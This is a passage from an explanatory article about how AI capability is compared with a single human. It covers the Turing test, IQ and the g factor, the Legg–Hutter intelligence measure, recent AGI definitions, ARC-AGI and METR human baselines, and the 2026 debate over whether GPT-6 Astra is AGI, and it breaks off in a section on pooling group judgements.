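# Human-level AI and the choice of one person as the measure

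## What "human-level" means and why it came to mean one person

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that matches human performance over a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and learning something new. Researchers, companies and forecasters use the phrase for a stage between today's programs and much stronger ones. Its meaning depends on whom the AI is compared with, since matching a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, a hospital, or the whole of science would be very different achievements. Most writers use an individual reference point, which means they judge AI by what one person can do. This habit is so common that people seldom argue for it.

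Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now a more familiar term than human-level AI. It means an AI system with broad rather than narrow competence, and writers usually set the bar at the level of one person. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article. It spread after 2002, when Shane Legg suggested it to a former colleague, the researcher Ben Goertzel, as a book title, according to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of the assumptions behind AGI definitions. Goertzel wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, such as a program that plays backgammon superbly and can do nothing else.

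Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far above human level across nearly all domains. Some definitions compare it with the best individuals, and others with large groups. Generality and strength are separate dimensions, though people often conflate AGI and ASI. As George Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

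A human baseline is the measured human performance that testers compare with an AI's score, such as the average mark of law graduates on a bar exam the AI also took. Testers have to choose which people to measure and whether those people work alone.

The choice of one person as the measure matters because much human ability does not belong to any single individual. In a busy restaurant, a waiter who sees a couple quarrelling and holds back the dessert menu is using social intelligence, an individual's skill at understanding, learning from and working with others. The kitchen staff send out two hundred plates, hot and in the right order, which no cook could do alone. They are using collective intelligence, the capability of a group as distinct from that of its members. The bread comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that generations have built up beyond what one person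 could invent alone, such as domesticated wheat, milling, yeast, ovens and written recipes.

Any one of the three can exist without the others. A kitchen full of perceptive, likeable cooks may still fail during dinner service because nobody settled who plates the fish. A surly baker who works alone draws on thousands of years of other people's knowledge of bread. Similarly, a chatbot that reads a customer's mood well has some social intelligence, but that doesn't make it anything like a well-run team.

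### From the imitation game to the ultraintelligent machine

The comparison with one person is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who must work out which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The machine is therefore measured against one man, by how often the interrogator goes wrong.

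Turing had good reasons for this design. Typed questions separate intellectual from physical capacities, and the interrogator can ask about almost any field, from sonnets to chess endings. He also made a testable forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, and hardly anyone noticed.

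Turing also based his account of the computer itself on a single person. He explained the digital computer as a replacement for a "human computer", a clerk who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. The machine's store corresponds to the paper and the rule book, and its control unit follows the rules in order, as the clerk does. Groups appear in the article as builders, because Turing wanted to allow for a machine made by a "team of engineers".

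The game is tied especially closely to a single person because it counts against a player to know or do more than one person plausibly could. Turing saw part of this, and conceded that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes thirty seconds to add two numbers and is off by a hundred. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a real contest in which the judges took a human for a machine because, as one of them explained, no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. A machine with the combined learning of an English department would have to hide most of it to pass. Turing's answer was that some thinking machines might fail the game, but playing it well would be enough.

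Psychologists, meanwhile, had spent half a century measuring people one at a time. In 1905 Alfred Binet published a test to assess children with learning problems. It had thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and he scored each child against others of the same age. The results predicted school performance well. Lewis Terman at Stanford adapted the test for Americans, and the US Army then used tests derived from it to sort recruits.

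The theory behind such tests came from the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he compared children's marks in unrelated school subjects and found that all of them correlated positively. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and music reached 0.51. Spearman proposed that one general ability enters into every test, together with a skill peculiar to that test. In modern notation, the mark of pupil i on test j is

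x(i,j) = λ(j) · g(i) + s(i,j)

where g(i) is the pupil's standing on the general factor, λ(j) is the test's "loading", or how strongly it depends on that factor, and s(i,j) is the rest. With marks and factor on a standard scale, and if the remainders have nothing in common, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Spearman's figures come close. The loadings of classics and French are 0.958 and 0.882, which gives 0.84 against the observed 0.83. For mathematics and music the product is 0.48 against 0.51.

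This common factor, the g factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a given mental test. Each i in the equation is one person. The g factor describes how individuals differ, so a psychologist can say where someone stands on it relative to other test-takers, but not how much of it that person has. Much later, researchers looked for a counterpart in groups, the c factor, by testing groups in place of pupils.

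Psychologists have disputed the meaning of g from the start. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations can arise without a general ability if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small, independent mental units. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply this objection to AI, arguing that researchers who use the same statistics to find a common factor in machines' scores have not shown that it has a single cause. A cautious psychologist can treat g as shorthand for the correlations and leave causes aside. This dispute matters less to the history of the individual reference point than the method both sides shared, in which one person worked alone through a sheet of questions with known answers.

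The statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated 1965) moved the comparison to the top of the human range. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

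Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", which covers everyone, but only one at a time. A machine that outperforms every individual designer does not necessarily outperform a design office of three hundred, and offices like that design most computers. Good does require the machine to be "far" better than any individual, and a large enough lead could exceed what the three hundred gain by working together. But the definition doesn't specify how large the lead must be. Later versions of the argument extend the comparison beyond individuals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that starts with human-level AI and ends, fairly rapidly, with systems far beyond "biological humanity as a whole".

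### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and his colleague Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without using humans as the measure. They wanted a definition that would fit a dog, a robot or a chatbot as well as a person. IQ would not work because it only places someone within a population. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance. So Legg and Hutter collected ten definitions of intelligence, most of them from psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. They found that the most basic shared feature was that intelligence is a property of an individual who interacts with an external environment. In summary, they wrote, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

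To make this exact, they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are strongly biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

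The measure itself is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history of the exchange so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. It contains the goal, because it fixes what earns reward.
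- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine". A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, since a short loop prints them; an equally long random string almost certainly has no short program.
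- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the result, the "universal intelligence" of the agent.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. An agent that is perfect in the 20-bit environment and fails completely in the 10-bit one scores about a thousandth as much as an agent with the opposite results. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. It does brilliantly in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. "Human-level" is not a natural mark on this scale, and Legg and Hutter would not guess where a human belongs on it. Much of the brain serves the human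 senses, and they thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

The weights rest on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. In practice, no program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine. Legg said in a 2023 podcast interview that he had moved towards human-level benchmarks because the human is the most natural reference machine for judging how complex a task is, according to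 jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter history of the term.

The formula includes many environments but only one agent, π. Everything outside π belongs to the environment, μ. Legg and Hutter mention in passing that culture is part of the agent's environment, and other people must be too, because the framework has only these two categories. In chess, the opponent is part of μ. When a colleague answers a question, the agent receives the answer as an observation. The measure therefore rewards social intelligence to some extent, since an agent that understands its colleagues will collect more reward in environments that contain them. But these environments probably have minute weight, because describing one that contains a functioning office presumably takes a very long program. The agent's score also doesn't measure the capability of the office as a whole.

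A defender of the measure can reply that the agent's boundary may be drawn around a group. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside the agent, and say that π could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. It could equally be a committee that votes on which button to push, a firm, or a research field. Turing had already treated machines this way, writing that the storage capacity of two joined computers is the sum of their separate capacities. On this reading, Υ applies to groups unchanged, and the charge that the definition leaves them out is false.

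I think the reply succeeds, but what it concedes is thin.

Suppose a single expert makes every decision in one group of ten while the other nine sit idle, and the members of another group of ten pool what they know and correct each other's mistakes. If both groups choose the same actions after every history, they have the same Υ. A thousand people also have the same Υ as one person with identical outputs, and a group that argues for a month between turns does not score lower for the delay. Legg and Hutter deliberately kept resources out of the definition, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Υ therefore can't be used to explain why one team outperforms another or to predict whether adding members would help.

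Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish two ways an account of AGI can be individualist. It can attribute intelligence to an isolated system rather than a collective, and it can call for testing a system alone rather than among others. The Legg–Hutter formula allows either option on both counts, but most AI benchmarks give one model a task to do by itself.

### Why one person remained the measure

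The reasons for choosing one person are mostly practical, since the mathematics did not require it. An individual is easy to test and can be retested a month later, when a good test should give about the same score. A group's membership may change in that time. Its score can also depend on its size, on who speaks first and on how long the members have known each other, and a tester has to settle all of this before the score means much.

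Psychology also supplied tests with scoring rules and decades of validation, and some AI researchers adopted them directly. In 2003, Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed calling a machine intelligent if and only if it does very well on every established, validated test of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter objected that these tests assume the test-taker is human. A human who does well on number sequences has broader abilities, but a machine could have only routines for solving such sequences and earn a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else.

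Work is another source of the habit, because employers fill jobs one worker at a time. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked experts about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Both compare the machine with one person in each job. But nobody could do most jobs, so a machine that could would have a range that no individual has ever had. Comparing one job at a time makes it easy to overlook how many people it takes to do them all.

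The way companies release AI also encourages people to compare it with one person. A company releases a model under one name on one date, and people attach claims about AGI to that name. Musser reports OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the release of its model Astra on 3 September 2026, and he lists that date alongside the fictional start dates of HAL 9000 and Skynet. Today's models can use other software to make up for their weaknesses, but the product still looks like a single character. Once such a standard is in use, it tends to stay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the sociologists Espeland and Stevens, who found that people increasingly take a common measure for granted as organisations arrange their work and money around it.

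Beyond convenience, the best argument for using an individual as the reference point is that a milestone should stay fixed. People today have much the same brains as people in 1950, but what humanity can do collectively has changed enormously and keeps changing, partly because of AI. An individual's results on intelligence tests are stable over time and predict academic performance, and testers can recruit enough people to measure both the average score and the spread. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, which Bostrom also uses as a yardstick. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to measure. A single person is also a standard that outsiders can picture, and jasmi.news describes the human benchmark as a clear proxy for learning, generalisation and economic impact.

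The individual is not a perfectly fixed measure either. A test-taker with seventy more years of textbooks to learn from, and perhaps a search engine, draws on cumulative culture. The tasks used to judge machines have changed too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people demote an ability to mere mechanism once a machine acquires it, and Scientific American describes how chess lost its standing as a proxy for thought after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. But the human standard in chess remained one person throughout.

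Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since nothing suggests that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. He is probably right, but an arbitrary point is still useful if people can agree when a machine has passed it and if something changes at that moment. One analyst is the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to hire one more. If the employer wonders whether machines could replace the whole department, however, the scores of analysts tested individually do not provide the right baseline.

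## How current definitions and tests compare AI with a person

Anyone who compares an AI with a person has to specify which person, which tasks, what tools and how much time. Current definitions of AGI differ widely on these points, and some leave them open. Several also seem to describe an individual but combine the abilities of many people into one imagined person.

### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its tests are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of mental test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those into narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. The paper assigns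 10 points to each of ten broad abilities, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
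| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of the 30-point rise came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, because neither keeps learning from new experience after training. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, so it had no scores for the newer systems that some people now call AGI.

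A system earns both science points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. In chemistry, proficiency requires the top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American school pupils take for university credit. That mark often puts a candidate in the top fifth.

Some tests ban search engines and other outside tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on these tools as one of the "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a serious weakness in another. Looking everything up may mask a model's unreliable recall, and rereading a huge transcript before each answer may mask its inability to form memories. The ban is reasonable for a test of mental abilities, since psychologists don't let people look up the answers either. It is less suited to a test of what people get done, because an educated adult at work has notes, software and colleagues.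 Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the AI. They treat a search engine as outside help, but they count the reasoning a model writes out before answering as its own.

Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their standard is an individual, not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people know. They also distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI", which could take over almost all work. But the adult they describe is more accomplished than an ordinary graduate. They say 100 points represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every dimension tested, including calculus, judging which of two notes is higher and drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Many people with good history degrees would probably lose points in science.

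A single total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They chose equal weights and accept that others would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates their definition highly for specifying exactly whom AI is compared with. It adds that the psychological theory predates arguments about AGI, but that researchers chose the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark with AI in mind and should disclose those choices.

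### Skilled people, one task at a time

Other definitions compare AI with people who are good at the task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a scale that Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues proposed. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled human. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scale treats breadth separately, so AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly as an example of narrow Expert AI. On this scale, the language models of 2024 were only Emerging AGI.

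The group that counts as "skilled adults" changes with the task. For translation it is translators, and for tax returns it is accountants. An AI at the 50th percentile on most tasks would therefore match a middling translator who was also a middling accountant, programmer and so on.

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify the number of humans or their skill, tools or time. It also leaves open whether "systems" means one program or several that share the work.

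Forecasters need a more definite measure. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers in its surveys when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most definitions ignore cost. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about "weakly general" AI, which must handle a Turing-style conversation, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The system has to reach the 75th percentile of students in the exam and learn the game within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. It must also be a single unified system, able for instance to explain its own exam answers, so a developer can't just bundle four specialist programs.

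The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts, sets a much harder standard. It defines AGI as a system that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

No human being meets that standard, which combines the skills of many specialists. A person who did would be better at actuarial work than 90% of actuaries, and likewise better than 90% of tax lawyers, translators and novelists at their work. Abilities tend to go together, as Spearman found with school marks. If scores in ten occupations follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, about one person in 600 would be in the top tenth for all ten, compared with one in ten billion if the abilities were unrelated. Both figures assume that everyone has trained for all ten jobs, but a working life has room for perhaps two or three.

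Asking about such a composite is reasonable. A government that wants to know when machines could do all office work needs to consider every occupation, and the 90th percentile is a sensible margin if employers are to trust the machines. But it is misleading to report the result as the arrival of AI as capable as "a human". An AI that beat 89 per cent of actuaries and 95 per cent of workers in every other occupation would fail the test, although no individual has ever come close to matching that range of ability.

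The imagined composite person also falls short of a real workforce because it leaves out coordination between specialists, who have to explain things to one another, wait for each other's work and settle disagreements. Even if a machine outperformed good professionals in separate tests of every job in a hospital, the tests would not show whether a group of such machines could run the hospital.

### What "100 per cent" means on ARC-AGI

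Composites also appear in human baselines that testers have measured. One example is *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a set of visual puzzles that require no specialist knowledge and were designed to be feasible for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

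Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public to get a baseline. The participants sat at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, and each worked alone for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. Their results were not clearly related to their occupation, technical experience or interest in puzzles.

Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the average human score at 60 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the announcement by the foundation that runs the benchmark, has the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". The two figures are compatible because the second refers to what a group of people solved between them. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved it in two attempts or fewer, and an average of about nine or ten people tried each task.

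A short calculation shows how far apart the two figures can be. Suppose nine people try a task, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.996

where 0.4⁹ is the chance that all nine fail and the last term is the chance that exactly one succeeds. So the panel would meet the standard on 99.6 per cent of tasks, even though each member fails two tasks in five.

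This assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that all the people are equally good, and that people fail independently of one another. None of this is quite true. If people instead solved half of the tasks 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 30 per cent of the time, the average would still be 60 per cent, but about a fifth of the harder tasks would have fewer than two solvers. The result also depends on how many people attempt each task. Chollet and colleagues report that between two and ten people attempted each one, and with only two, both would have to succeed.

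The figure is exactly 100 per cent because the foundation removed the tasks that did not meet the standard. If the public had been much worse at the puzzles, fewer tasks would have remained, but the figure would have been the same. Some hard tasks also pass by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is still a 23 per cent chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it.

The average also depends on what one counts. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts when results are grouped by task, and in 66 per cent when each test grid counts separately. Across all the tasks they tried out, including those they later dropped, the figure was 62 per cent. They counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who glanced at a puzzle and moved on lowered the human score. The human figures for the first version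 of the benchmark were instead the scores of two individual testers, who got 97 and 98 per cent on its private tasks.

ARC Prize's results list from late September 2026 gives OpenAI's GPT-6 a score of 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is far above the average participant and a little below the panel, so whether the model has passed the human baseline depends on which of the two is used. The panel's members did not confer or have to agree on an answer, whereas a real group of nine would have had to work out who was right. The foundation gave "humans" credit whenever two people were right, even if the other seven were confidently wrong.

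The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people and again calls the benchmark 100 per cent solvable by humans. It lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of those plays (42 per cent) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

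ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions an AI needs on each level with a human baseline. The organisers first used the second-best human on each level. This baseline could combine near-best results from different people, and one lucky early choice in a game could make it almost unreachable. The organisers later switched to the median player on each level. To score 100 per cent, an AI now has to complete every level at least as efficiently as that player. This standard is much closer to ordinary human efficiency, but most of the people tested did not finish the games.

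### METR's time horizon

The percentage of tasks an AI completes indicates little about their size. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's size by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

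Because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, the horizon can be read off a fitted curve. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = b · (log h − log t)

where t is the time a skilled person takes, p is the model's chance of success, h is its horizon and b says how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. If b is 1, the odds of success are simply h divided by t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has even odds on a two-hour task, odds of 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (20 per cent) on an eight-hour task. This is why the horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is much shorter than the usual headline figure.

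OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks are becoming too easy to measure newer models' horizons reliably, so *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding, follows METR's rule of leaving models with horizons above 16 hours out of the fitted trend.

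The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of task, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also notes that the comparison has limits, since models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds and quickly finish other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

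Human time also doesn't track difficulty for AI evenly across task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

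METR's scale is also based on how long one worker takes, and this is the difficulty that matters most here. The expert may differ from task to task, perhaps a security specialist or a machine-learning engineer, but each task has somebody who can do all of it, whereas a team project does not. Suppose five engineers build a piece of software in an eight-hour day. They put in 40 hours of work, so the project's length could be counted as eight hours or 40. The scale requires the time one engineer would have needed alone. She might take less than 40 hours, since she would have no meetings to attend, or several months, if she first had to learn two of her colleagues' specialities.

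*The Customer Is the Builder* converts the scale into familiar units, with 8 hours as a workday, 40 as a workweek, 167 as a workmonth and 2,000 as a workyear. Fifty people who work together for a week also put in 2,000 hours, but an AI that can do what one expert does alone in a year can't necessarily do what those fifty did, especially if they included chemists, lawyers and a plant manager. Total person-hours are a fair measure of length when work divides cleanly, and managers routinely budget that way, but designing a new aircraft doesn't divide cleanly. Kwa and colleagues predict only that AI may automate many software tasks that take humans a month, if their results carry over to real work.

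### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

These differences became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on "about this time" as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". He had already made a similar claim in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. OpenAI did not formally claim to have achieved AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard.

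The AGI Society responded a week later with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. One of these comes from the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who set ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited their list in his reply to Huang.

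Astra completed 97.6 per cent of tasks in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6 per cent in OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4 per cent in AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Without workers' scores on the same tasks, these results don't show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's Charter.

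The result that drew the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in another. As Business Standard explains, both runs used the same model. Astra lost its internal reasoning after every move in the standard setup but could keep it in the other. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves, although it depends on OpenAI's own software. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. This fits an observation in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize nevertheless warns against treating the result as proof of AGI,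 since the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

The AGI Society also argues that what several systems have done is not evidence of what Astra can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The society's own table uses results from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and some other tests, because nobody has run those tests on Astra. An AGI assembled from the best results of several models would be the machine equivalent of the imagined professional who excels at every job.

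Before Astra, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Comment for *Nature* that AGI exists. According to Johnson's report for the university, they say people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence and expect an AGI to know everything and solve every problem, but "no individual human can do that". Specialists make mistakes in their own fields, and everyone has false memories and biases. They argue that if such gaps don't stop a person from being generally intelligent, they shouldn't disqualify a machine. They also say a body isn't essential, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They describe three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle one requires olympiad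 gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They judge that current language models have reached the first two.

This is a good answer to anyone who would withhold the name AGI until a machine has mastered everything. It also applies the comparison with one person more consistently than many critics do, because it requires no more of a machine than of a person. But even if some gaps are harmless, others may not be. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with one person, and they gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, a deficit that would be a medical condition in an adult. The two groups disagree about whether lasting learning is essential to general intelligence or is, like having a body, a human trait that general intelligence doesn't require. The middle tier is also something of a composite of different people,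 since very few people have an olympiad medal and could also solve PhD-level problems in several fields.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence isn't general. They say evolution has specialised it for survival in the physical world, and people overlook this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history but is good only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. On this view, an AI that matches a person is no more general than the person, so "human-level" is a poor name for generality.

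Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter described universal intelligence as the ability to do well in all computable environments. Hassabis calls human brains "extremely general" because, he says, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true in principle, real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

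Both sides have a point, and their disagreement depends partly on how many people they have in mind. One person can't learn in a lifetime everything that Hassabis's argument allows for. In practice, much of the extra memory comes from books and much of the extra time from other people. Goldfeder and colleagues touch on this when they discuss the claim that human intelligence as a whole is general because it can specialise in medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess. Different people specialise in these fields, so the claim applies more to humanity than to any one person.

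In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and also do tasks that humans can't. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks, which avoids the endless list of benchmarks that they think makes OpenAI's definition impossible to assess. But "anything important that we can do" covers everything that surgeons, composers and plumbers can do between them, so their proposal still compares AI with a composite of many people.

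## How human groups solve problems that their members cannot

An imaginary professional who excels at every job never has to work with anyone, but real people do. Together they sometimes reach answers that none of them had beforehand, and sometimes do worse than the best of them would have done alone. Anyone who proposes a group as the measure for AI needs to know what groups add and when.

We can compare a group's performance with that of its average member, its best member, or an ideal group that uses everything its members know. These are very different standards, and some disputes about whether groups are "smarter" than individuals come from mixing them up.

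### Pooling judgements

Pooling combines separate judgements, such as estimates or votes, into one answer by a fixed rule, such as taking the mean or following the majority. The members don't have to meet. In 1906, visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth guessed what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton collected 787 of their guesses. The mean was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

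For numerical estimates, an identity explains the gain:

squared error of the group mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

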